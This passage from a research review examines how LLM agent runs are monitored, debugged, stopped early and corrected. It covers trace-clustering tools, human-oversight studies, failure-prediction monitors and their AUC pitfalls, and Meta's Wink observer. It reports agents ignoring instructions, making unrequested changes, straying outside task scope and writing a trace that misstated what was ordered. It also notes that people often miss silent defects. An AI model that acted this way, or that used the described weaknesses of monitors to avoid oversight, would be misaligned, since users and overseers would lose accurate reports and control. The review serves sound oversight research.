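| Traces and feedback | 68.0% | 1.09 cents | 229 seconds |

With feedback, the agent solved an average of 13.6 of the 20 tasks instead of 13. That difference is about as large as the ordinary variation between repeats, so the experiment doesn't establish that feedback raised the success rate. Costs fell by 15.5%, and a little under half of that saving came from the traces alone.

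A program, rather than a person, gave the feedback. When the benchmark's tests showed that a run had failed, the program sent the agent a fixed hint to look for the root cause more carefully and make a minimal correction. A real user might give a much more specific hint but would often not know for certain that the run had failed.

The costs in the table cover only the 20 test tasks. If an operator ran the 30 training tasks solely to collect skills, and each cost as much as an ordinary task, the operator would need about 190 later tasks to recover that cost, plus more to cover the model calls that wrote the skills. If the training tasks were part of normal work, the operator would need to recover only the cost of the extra attempts and model calls.

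### Questions about thousands of runs

An operator with 10,000 runs a day can read only a few of them. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including an affected run. Even then, the reader may dismiss the fault as an isolated error, because agents often work around a fault and complete the task.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a search tool in production that mishandled certain valid search patterns and reported that there were no matches. In each trace, the agent appeared to have looked for something that wasn't there and then tried another approach. The large number of near-identical failed searches stood out only when the system grouped similar steps from many runs.

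Taxi, which Dar's company Rival built, takes the following steps:

1. It imports the runs, splits them into steps and represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers.
2. An ordinary clustering algorithm groups steps with similar numbers. Text patterns can define other groups, such as all steps that contain a particular error message. Neither method needs a language model to read every step.
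3. A language model names each group from a small sample. In a more careful version, a coding agent reads typical and untypical members of each group, then splits groups that mix several behaviours and merges those that overlap.
4. People and agents query the groups and the full text in SQL, the standard language for databases. They can ask, for example, how often a tool error occurs or which runs contain it.
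5. Once developers understand a fault, they can save a query for it as a check on future runs. They can attach known bad runs to the check, and Taxi reports an error if the check fails to catch them.

The other production cases are similar. An expired access token caused authentication failures in many unrelated runs. Agents kept trying to use a program that wasn't installed. In thousands of steps, agents looked up the same unchanging fact about a company's infrastructure, which used little computation in any one run but a lot in total. In another group of steps, agents investigated material outside the scope of their task, although they completed the task.

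Dar also analysed 10,515 runs, with 87,140 steps, from a public benchmark in which four agents judged 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. All four agents were marked wrong on 574 of the warnings, though only about 120 such cases would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Almost half of the 574 came from a single code repository. The code the agents cited there looked vulnerable, so some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. An operator who read only one of these runs would probably have tried to correct the agent.

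Runs that hit the step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a piece of code was defined. Dar suggests repairing the search tool instead of changing the model.

These examples show the kinds of fault such a system can reveal, but not how many it misses. Dar does not compare Taxi with other methods, such as reading a random sample, and the production cases are anecdotes from Taxi's users. Poor grouping can hide a pattern, and groups may become outdated as behaviour changes. Taxi also needs to be adapted before it can handle runs with several agents.

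A collection of runs is most useful once a developer knows what to look for. After finding the omitted footnote in one cycling run, the developer could search for other runs where a source mentions a change in how the data were collected and the agent's summary does not. Grouping similar steps would probably not have revealed the omission, because a summary without a footnote looks like any other summary.

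### Whether a person can keep watch

A person watching a run live may be too slow to correct it. The cycling run took 40 seconds, while AgentGUI's participants needed 90 seconds to answer one question about a finished run, even with directions. AGDebugger's participants read for ten minutes before their first edit. A person can therefore correct a short run only if the harness pauses it. A run of several hours leaves enough time, but the person has to be paying attention.

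In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of twelve participants said they wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Each participant supervised three tasks at once, which the researchers had chosen because the agent sometimes failed at them. In 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, the person and the agent together got the task wrong. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, although the order contained only two.

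Paying attention to an agent's work may not be enough to catch its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, even when they were actively checking. Some made only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it.

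Developers' habits make such mistakes likely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee of correctness because agent-written code is hard to review. A silent defect like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passes those tests.

One response is to involve people only at chosen points. Magentic-UI, the system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks the user to review the plan before the agent starts and to approve any irreversible action. Developers already divide their attention similarly. Those Dhanorkar studied set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and designers. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished, but some watched the intermediate steps of ambiguous or risky tasks.

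The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them, so a person can be asked about a problematic action at the right time and still approve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite another study in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent to the right degree.

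Some points at which to call in a person are easy to choose. The harness knows when an agent is about to send an email or cancel an appointment, so it can ask for approval without predicting whether the run will fail. These are also the actions that a debugger cannot reverse. A failed test is also a good time to ask, since people respond well to visible failures. Silent failures produce no such signal, so the harness would need either a fixed checkpoint or a monitor that can recognise trouble.

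What the person sees at that point probably matters as much as the timing. If the orchestrator in the cycling run had asked for approval of its final answer, the operator would have seen a plausible ranking of five cities and might well have approved it. If it had instead quoted the footnote and asked whether the counts were comparable, the operator would have had a chance to catch the error, but the system would first have had to identify the footnote as important.

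## Can a failing run be recognised and stopped early?

A monitor that recognised failing runs from their early steps could save a lot of computation. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of a coding agent running on a laptop. The agent solved 94 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A failed run used about twice as much energy as a successful one, and failed runs accounted for 90% of the total. A single failed run could use 3% of a laptop's battery.

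AgentStop monitors a run using signals the model already produces: the ten least probable tokens at each step, the length of the output, and the overlap with the previous step. In a simulation on recorded runs, one check after step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. The monitor's AUC in the first ten steps was only 0.6 to 0.7. On web research with a much smaller model, it did no better than guessing. Stopping more runs did not always save more energy, because when the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded, the energy already used on that run is wasted.

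Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition for when stopping pays. Suppose that stopping avoids a share *g* of the cost of all runs, the monitor costs a share *m*, and a share *r* of the would-be successes are stopped by mistake. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

which is a saving only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. With *g* at 20%, *m* at 1% and *r* at 5%, the cost per solved task falls by 15%. If the monitor costs 25% instead, the cost rises by 11%.

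### A monitor with a limit on false alarms

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, a monitor built from a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. FailFast adds less than 1% to the computation. It reads the task description, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Because it needs only this text, it also works with closed models.

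Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained FailFast on data from 11 runs on each of 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A long run has only one final result, which is little help in judging any particular step. They therefore replayed the agent's commands, tested the intermediate code and recorded how many of the tests that a correct fix should make pass were already passing. They trained FailFast to predict this progress as well as the final result. They also trained it on pairs of a successful and a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, so that it could not rely only on which tasks are hard.

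FailFast makes no checks in the first 20 steps, when its predictions are unreliable. After that, it combines the predicted result, the predicted test progress and the share of the step limit already used. It raises an alarm once enough steps look bad. The operator chooses a target false-positive rate, and the threshold is set to catch as many failures as possible without exceeding that rate.

The test covered 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, of which 333 would succeed if left alone. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

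| False-positive target | Failing runs stopped, of 167 | Good runs stopped, of 333 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 16 | 20.4% |
| 10% | 76 | 33 | 28.0% |
| 25% | 114 | 80 | 49.0% |

At the 5% target, the agent solved 317 tasks instead of 333 and used about 16% fewer tokens per solved task. The same monitor, without retraining, saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash. On Qwen3.6-27B, an adapted version of AgentStop saved 12.5%, and a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half of FailFast's saving.

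A monitor like this doesn't help with short runs. The cycling run has only eight model calls, so FailFast would never have checked it.

### Restarting with the earlier edits on offer

An operator can also use an alarm to start a new attempt. The second half of the system, RestartSmart, keeps the code edits from the stopped run but not its conversation. Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that a written summary of the failed attempt tended to make the new agent repeat the same faulty reasoning.

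After an alarm, RestartSmart waits until the agent makes another edit and then takes five steps without editing, so that it doesn't save a half-finished change. The new run starts with the original code and a full step limit. The new agent has a tool for viewing, applying or removing the old edits, which the prompt describes as unverified. A cold restart gives the new agent nothing from the first run.

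At the 25% false-positive target, FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 runs:

| | No monitor | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 80 stopped runs that would have succeeded | 80 | 58 | 73 |
| Successes among the 114 stopped runs that would have failed | 0 | 23 | 33 |
| Success rate over all 500 runs | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 0% | 18.2% | 43.8% |

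With the edits available, the agent spoiled fewer good runs and rescued more bad ones. It lost 7 of the 80 good runs when the system waited for the edits to settle before saving them, and 15 when the system saved them immediately after the alarm.

The 26 additional successes took as many tokens as 219 average runs, or more than eight runs per success, while the agent normally needs 1.5. That may be acceptable to an operator who needs a particular bug fixed, but an operator with plenty of other tasks waiting would probably solve more of them by using the tokens there.

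### Cheaper checks and their side effects

StopLoss uses larger monitors, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but trains them more simply. Liang and colleagues label every part of a failed run as failing, so they do not need to test intermediate code. The monitor reads the last three actions and their results at step 5 and every three steps after that. The main version averages the scores of five trained copies and costs about $0.00024 per check. Liang and colleagues chose its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set.

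| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 4.5% saving in the first row comes from only nine stopped runs, six of them failures. In the third row, the agent used less per solved task but solved 28% fewer tasks, 104 instead of 144. The operator had asked for a loss of at most 5%.

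Successful runs by this agent were longer on SWE-bench Pro, so the monitor had more chances to stop them by mistake. Ruan, Huang and colleagues point out in *Doomed from the Start* (2026) that two checks, each letting 98% of successful runs continue, may together let through only 96%. A threshold therefore has to limit false alarms over the whole run, and it may need adjusting when the tasks change.

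StopLoss's clearest advantage is that each check is cheap. On SWE-bench Verified, the GPT-5.6 Luna runs cost $28.44. Monitoring them with the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, compared with $0.44 for StopLoss. Claude Opus 5 ranked the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs much more accurately than StopLoss did, but it lost money overall because it avoided 16% of their cost and added 45% for monitoring.

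### Labelling the point where a run goes wrong

If every step of a failed run is labelled as failing, the monitor learns to treat sensible early steps as signs of failure, even though successful runs begin the same way. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by marking the first serious error in each failed run that the agent never corrects and that is linked to the failure. They label every step before it as on track.

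In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of choosing the year, and it never recovered. The monitor's estimated risk stayed below the alarm threshold until that step and then crossed it.

Pan and colleagues trained the same simple predictors with both kinds of label and stopped every run whose estimated risk exceeded 0.5. The predictors trained on final results stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on key steps stopped about 28%. Part of this drop may occur because labelling fewer steps as failing lowers the scores in general. An operator could also reduce false stops by raising the threshold.

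When the operator allowed the monitor to stop 20% of successful runs, the best version caught about 44% of failures on both web benchmarks. With a limit of 5%, it caught 23% to 24%. A stop counted only if it came at or after the key step.

The labels are uncertain. A language model chose the key steps after reading the whole run, and in a check on 150 runs, its choice was within one step of the human label 80% of the time. But Shen and colleagues found, using restarts, that a step that looks like the first mistake often doesn't lower the agent's chance of success.

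### A monitor that knows only the task

The main objection to these results is that the monitors may only be telling easy tasks from hard ones. EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two tasks from the Django project. An agent attempts each task ten times. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a monitor gives every run of the easy task a high score and every run of the hard task a low one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

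| Pair | Number | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy task, failure on the hard task | 81 | Right |
| Success and failure on the same task | 18 | Tie, which counts as half |
| Success on the hard task, failure on the easy task | 1 | Wrong |

The pooled AUC, which mixes runs of different tasks, is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 pairs from the same task. Here it is 0.50, so the monitor is no better than chance at predicting which attempt at a task will fail.

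The two measures are related by

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In this example *w* is 18%, but in the large collections of runs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues analysed it was at most 0.07%. A monitor could go from guessing to perfect within each task and its pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.001. In one collection, a score based only on how often the agent had failed the same task in its other runs reached a pooled AUC of 0.945.

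Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same effect in mathematical reasoning. A reconstruction of an earlier monitor had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, but its AUC was 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Bulut points out that with one attempt per problem, *w* is zero, so the pooled AUC cannot show whether a monitor recognises bad attempts. StopLoss and the web-agent monitor were both tested on one run per task for each agent, so their results leave this question open.

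### What the first 20,000 tokens reveal

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the within-task AUC of several kinds of monitor on 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and harness. Some monitors counted actions such as file reads, edits and tests, one compared the meaning of the opening messages, and another was trained only on differences between attempts at the same task. They also adapted FailFast's 0.6-billion-parameter monitor, but without its training on intermediate tests.

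After 20,000 tokens, the adapted monitor had a within-task AUC of 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51), no better than chance. The other monitors also scored close to 0.50, and the result was similar for easy and hard tasks. Inactivity doesn't explain this, because 88% of the runs in the largest collection had already executed a test by then and 33% had edited code.

In that collection, the within-task AUC of the action counts improved slowly as the runs went on:

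| Tokens used | Within-task AUC | Runs still active |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

By the time the signal appears, many runs have finished and the rest have less budget left to save. Even at the end of a run, a measure of how much of the reference fix the agent's edits covered had a within-task AUC of only 0.62.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also found that the signal grows during a run and is stronger in less capable agents. After ten steps, the within-task AUC was 0.64 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 for one with 405 billion. Across 17 models in another collection, more capable agents tended to fail less predictably. If this pattern holds, early stopping may become harder as models improve.

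### Why a learned restart can beat a random one

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. At 20,000 tokens, the harness either continued the run or replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts had to fit within a shared limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the runs that scored below the median gave these results:

| Harness and model | Continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
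|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

In two of the four settings, learned restarts beat the same number of random ones, although the monitors couldn't separate good attempts from bad ones. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one. Without restarts, it would solve the easy task 80 times and never solve the hard one. A restarted attempt at the easy task succeeds only 50% of the time because it has less budget.

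A monitor that detects only task difficulty restarts all 100 attempts at the hard task, and the agent still gets its 80 successes on the easy one. If the 100 restarts were chosen at random instead, 50 would fall on each task. The agent would then succeed in 40 of the easy attempts left alone and 25 of those restarted, or 65 in total. The monitor therefore gains 15 successes over random restarts by leaving the easy task alone. But continuing every run also gives 80 successes, without the 100 restarts.

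Srinivasan and colleagues separate the two sources of the gain exactly:

*V*(learned) − *V*(random) = Σₜ (*n*ₜ/*N*) *D̄*ₜ *v̄*ₜ + (1/*N*) Σₜ Σᵢ (*D*ᵢ − *D̄*ₜ)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*ₜ)

*V* is the success rate and *N* is the number of runs, of which *n*ₜ are still active on task *t*. For each run *i*, *v*ᵢ is the change in expected success from restarting it, and *D*ᵢ is how much more often the learned policy restarts it than the random policy does. A bar means the average for a task. The first term is the gain from choosing which tasks to restart, and the second is the gain from choosing which runs to restart within each task.

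In the example, the easy task has *D̄* = −0.5 and *v̄* = −0.3, and the hard task has *D̄* = +0.5 and *v̄* = 0. The first term is therefore ½ × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 percentage points, which is 15 of the 200 runs. The second term is zero.

The results on real data are similar. The largest gain over random restarts was 1.98 percentage points, of which 1.75 came from choosing tasks. Choosing attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points across the four settings.

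Continuing was better than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 configurations, with a higher success rate and fewer tokens on average. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one a restart policy raised the success rate by less than 0.01 points but used more tokens. Half of the configurations were hardly a fair test, because limits of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens left most replacements too little budget to finish. But continuing was also better in 111 of the 112 configurations with limits of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens.

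### Confidence is most useful at the end

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents doing research tasks to state their confidence at every step, testing five models on three sets of difficult questions. Confidence stated with the final answer had an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no uncertainty signal, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60 on average, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

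Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It found the right person only after adding the Nobel Prize to the search. Its early confidence was about a search it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run.

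An alarm that flagged runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point was correct 68% of the time. Since 62% of all runs failed, flagging runs at random would have been almost as accurate. The alarm was correct 95% of the time when the same threshold was applied at the end of the run, but it caught fewer than half of the failures.

The paper therefore recommends letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low and telling it that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run. The comparison did not include stopping a run early and restarting it, so it doesn't show whether that works better than letting the run finish first.

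Coding agents may give earlier signs. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents' confidence halfway through a run predicted its outcome with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that file edits commit a coding agent to its approach, while a search agent can change its query. However, these AUCs compare runs of different tasks, so the agents' confidence may partly have reflected how hard each task was.

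### Where the findings conflict

The findings differ partly because the monitors judge runs at different points. Srinivasan and colleagues found no useful signal at 20,000 tokens, whereas FailFast waits 20 steps and can raise its alarm much later. FailFast also learned from intermediate tests, which the version by Srinivasan and colleagues did not. It could therefore recognise some bad attempts that the other monitors missed.

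FailFast's results suggest that this ability is limited, at least for the strongest agent tested. When the monitor could see the task description but not the recent steps, it caught 22.8% of failures at the 5% target, compared with 30.5% for the full version. The cold restarts are stronger evidence. Of the 194 runs that FailFast stopped at the 25% target, 80 would have succeeded if they had continued, and 81 succeeded after a cold restart. If the monitor had picked out unusually bad attempts, fresh attempts at the same tasks should have done better than the stopped ones would have. Chance could hide a gain of about a dozen successes, but not a large one.

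Cold restarts helped the weaker agents slightly more. At the 10% target, they raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, 1.8 for Gemma4-31B and 0.6 for Qwen3.6-27B, the strongest. This fits the finding that weaker agents' failures are easier to recognise, although three models are not much evidence.

The studies do not conflict about cold restarts, which gained almost nothing for the strongest agent in one study and did worse than continuing the run in the other. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test restarts that keep the edits. In Wang, Lyu and colleagues' experiment, these did 5 points better than cold restarts, which is evidence for saving the work whether or not the monitor chose the right runs. Restarting with the edits kept might help as much at a random point.

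It is also easier for a monitor to save tokens than to increase the number of tasks solved. It can reduce the tokens used per solved task just by stopping runs on hard tasks, since few of them would have succeeded. But if the monitor has only learned to recognise hard tasks, the operator could skip those tasks before using any tokens on them. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues simulated this on a set of coding tasks with a total budget of 2 million tokens. Attempting the tasks in turn solved 53, while prioritising tasks that another model had found easy solved 162.

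In a similar test with another agent, adding an early monitor to this ordering did not help. A monitor would have needed a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth adding, but the early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Operators with new tasks would gain less from the ordering because they have no earlier results to rank the tasks by. They may also need the hard tasks done, in which case a low cost per solved task is not enough.

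The budget rules also differ. Srinivasan and colleagues make both attempts share one limit, while Wang, Lyu and colleagues give the new run a full step limit and report the additional tokens separately. In Bulut's mathematics experiments, continuing the model's existing reasoning beat starting again in all nine cases with an exactly equal token budget. With a larger budget, fresh attempts reached the required success rate in 11 of 13 cases. Bulut had selected cases in which continuing usually worked, which favours continuing. Even so, the existing reasoning seems mainly to have saved tokens, and a fresh attempt could often catch up with more tokens.

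### The comparison that would settle it

To test whether early stopping is worthwhile, researchers would need to run each task several times, under one limit on the total tokens used for that task. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, they would copy the agent's state and try four options from that point: continue, restart from scratch, restart but keep the edits made so far, or let the run finish and retry only if the final confidence is low. They would also need to repeat the restarts at random points, with as many restarts as there were alarms and at similar stages of the run.

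The monitor would be worth having if restarting with the old edits solved more tasks than continuing or retrying at the end, and if restarting at alarms worked better than restarting at random points. If random points worked just as well, the benefit would come from a fresh start with the old edits, and a simple timer could replace the monitor. If continuing or retrying at the end solved the most tasks, the operator should let runs finish.

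None of these studies makes that comparison, but Wang, Lyu and colleagues may be able to answer part of the question without running any more agents. They recorded 11 runs of every task, so they could calculate FailFast's within-task AUC at the moment of each alarm.

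## Does correcting an agent while it runs help or harm?

After an alarm, the harness can correct the agent instead of ending the run. It can give the agent a hint, undo its last action or shorten what it reads, and the agent then continues with the work it has already done. This avoids the main drawback of a restart, but a false alarm can still do harm by leading the agent to abandon a correct answer. Li and colleagues' pilot with redirection covered only ten tasks, too few to show whether such corrections help. In one larger experiment, corrections cut an agent's successes by more than half, while in another they more than doubled the number of successes.

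### Counting recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without interventions. In one series, an agent using the model Qwen-3-8B attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A small model called the critic scored each action, and when it predicted failure, the harness intervened. Seven failures became successes and 11 successes became failures:

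| | Failed with interventions | Succeeded with interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed without | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Succeeded without | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The other 82 tasks had the same outcome both times, so the success rate fell by 4 points (7 − 11). Without interventions, the agent failed on *p* = 42% of the tasks. With them, it succeeded on 7 of those 42 tasks, a recovery rate *r* of 17%, and failed on 11 of the other 58, a disruption rate *d* of 19%. Vasudev and colleagues' formula for the change in success subtracts disruptions, (1 − *p*) × *d* = 11% of all tasks, from recoveries, *p* × *r* = 7%. At these rates, interventions would help only an agent that fails on more than 53% of tasks, the threshold given by *d* / (*r* + *d*).

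The formula is true by definition for the runs in the table. It becomes a prediction when an operator estimates *r* and *d* on a few tasks and applies them to others.

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, where the same agent usually fails. In a pilot of 50 tasks, *p* was about 0.89, *r* about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82. The failure rate is above it, so interventions should help, and the expected gain is

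0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. Undoing the last action raised success in the pilot by 4.7 points, but that agreement is no test of the method, because the rates came from the same runs. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent succeeded 5.8% of the time without interventions and 6.9% to 8.6% with them. The pilot therefore predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size.

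The largest gain was 2.8 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four tested settings.

The pilot also had few successful runs that interventions could disrupt. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, of which 16 succeeded without interventions and 9 of those 16 failed when interventions were added. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, which would put the threshold between 74% and 86%. If an agent rarely fails, the recovery rate is hard to estimate instead. A 50-task pilot can reveal a collapse in performance, but it can't reliably distinguish a three-point gain from a three-point loss.

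### Large losses from a seemingly accurate critic

The critic has 0.6 billion parameters and an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. After an alarm, the harness did one of two things. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place and told the agent that it might lead to failure. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps. Vasudev and colleagues tested both interventions with the critic's original scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, which makes four settings:

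| Benchmark | Model | Success without interventions | Best of four settings | Worst of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
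| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA even in its best setting. Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer at once, but the critic raised an alarm, so it began to search. The search triggered another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A harness that required an answer before the last step might have prevented some of these failures.

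The critic raised many false alarms despite its AUC of 0.94. In the series of 100 questions above, 78 runs had at least three interventions. Only 42 runs would have failed without them, so the harness must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of at least 62%. A critic can rank runs well and still score most of them above the cut-off. The AUC also came from only 21 test tasks. Because it mixed steps from different tasks, it may partly reflect how hard each task was.

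The agent succeeded on 51.0% of HotPotQA tasks when the critic chose when to intervene, and on 49.0% when interventions were equally frequent but random. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. The result could also mean that the critic was little better than chance at choosing when to interrupt.

The comparison between models is better evidence that the agent's reaction matters. With the original scores, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 received similar numbers of interventions, averaging 2.50 and 2.78 per task, but rollbacks left GLM's success rate on HotPotQA unchanged and lowered MiniMax's by 26 points. The paper's pooled counts for each model are less useful because they conflict with its main results. MiniMax's counts are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged.

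### The ceiling for a perfect critic

If a critic interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues put this gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice without interventions and always choosing the better result would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this requires a perfect way to identify it.

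For Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary second attempt would rescue about 26% of the failures, compared with 18% for a rollback. An agent doesn't always get the same result twice, so some of the measured recoveries and disruptions would have occurred without any intervention. This chance variation raises both *r* and *d* but, on average, cancels out in the overall change.

The ceiling applies only to the intervention tested. Rollbacks and general warnings give the agent no information about what went wrong. Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote. With this change, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without interventions, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Intervening only after step 5 reduced the harm to Qwen on HotPotQA, but late rollbacks on ALFWorld gave a success rate of 4.3%, lower than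 without interventions.

### Reminders in production

Wink, the observer that runs alongside Meta's coding agents, gives more specific advice. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether Wink has finished a review. If the review found a misbehaviour, the harness inserts the advice in a marked block that the user doesn't see. In one run, the user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reading the changes itself. The advice named the tool and the required setting, and the agent then used the tool.

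Nanda and colleagues used language models to classify about 42,800 production runs and found misbehaviour in 29.2% of them. The most common kinds were ignoring instructions (16.0%) and repeated tool-call failures (14.0%), followed by unrequested changes (6.6%) and loops (5.2%).

Another model judged recovery by reading the 15 steps after an intervention. It counted a recovery if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs with a single intervention and 79.1% of the 5,360 runs with several. The 90.9% figure probably overstates how well one reminder works, because an agent that kept misbehaving would often have received a second reminder and moved into the other group. The combined rate is 84.9%. When people checked a small sample of the model's judgements, about one in seven of the recoveries it had counted was wrong.

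These figures also don't show how many agents would have recovered by themselves. In a separate test with a comparison group, the observer reported misbehaviour in 18.6% of its reviews when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave advice. Advice can't prevent the first sign of a misbehaviour, so the rate couldn't have fallen to zero. But a fall of less than a fifth suggests that many misbehaviours would have ended soon anyway.

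The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in which half of the production traffic had Wink switched on:

| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% |
| Times an engineer had to step in, per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3%, not statistically significant |

These averages include runs in which nothing went wrong. If the entire token saving came from the 29% of runs with misbehaviour, and those runs were of average length, the saving in them was about 18%. Nanda and colleagues do not say whether the token count includes the tokens the observer used.

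None of these measures shows whether the agents completed more tasks. An agent can recover from a misbehaviour, such as repeatedly rereading a file, and still write a faulty patch. In the *DeLoop* experiment, training removed most of a small model's loops but hardly changed its success rate. Engineers may step in less often because the work is better, or because they notice fewer of its faults.

### Shortening what the agent reads

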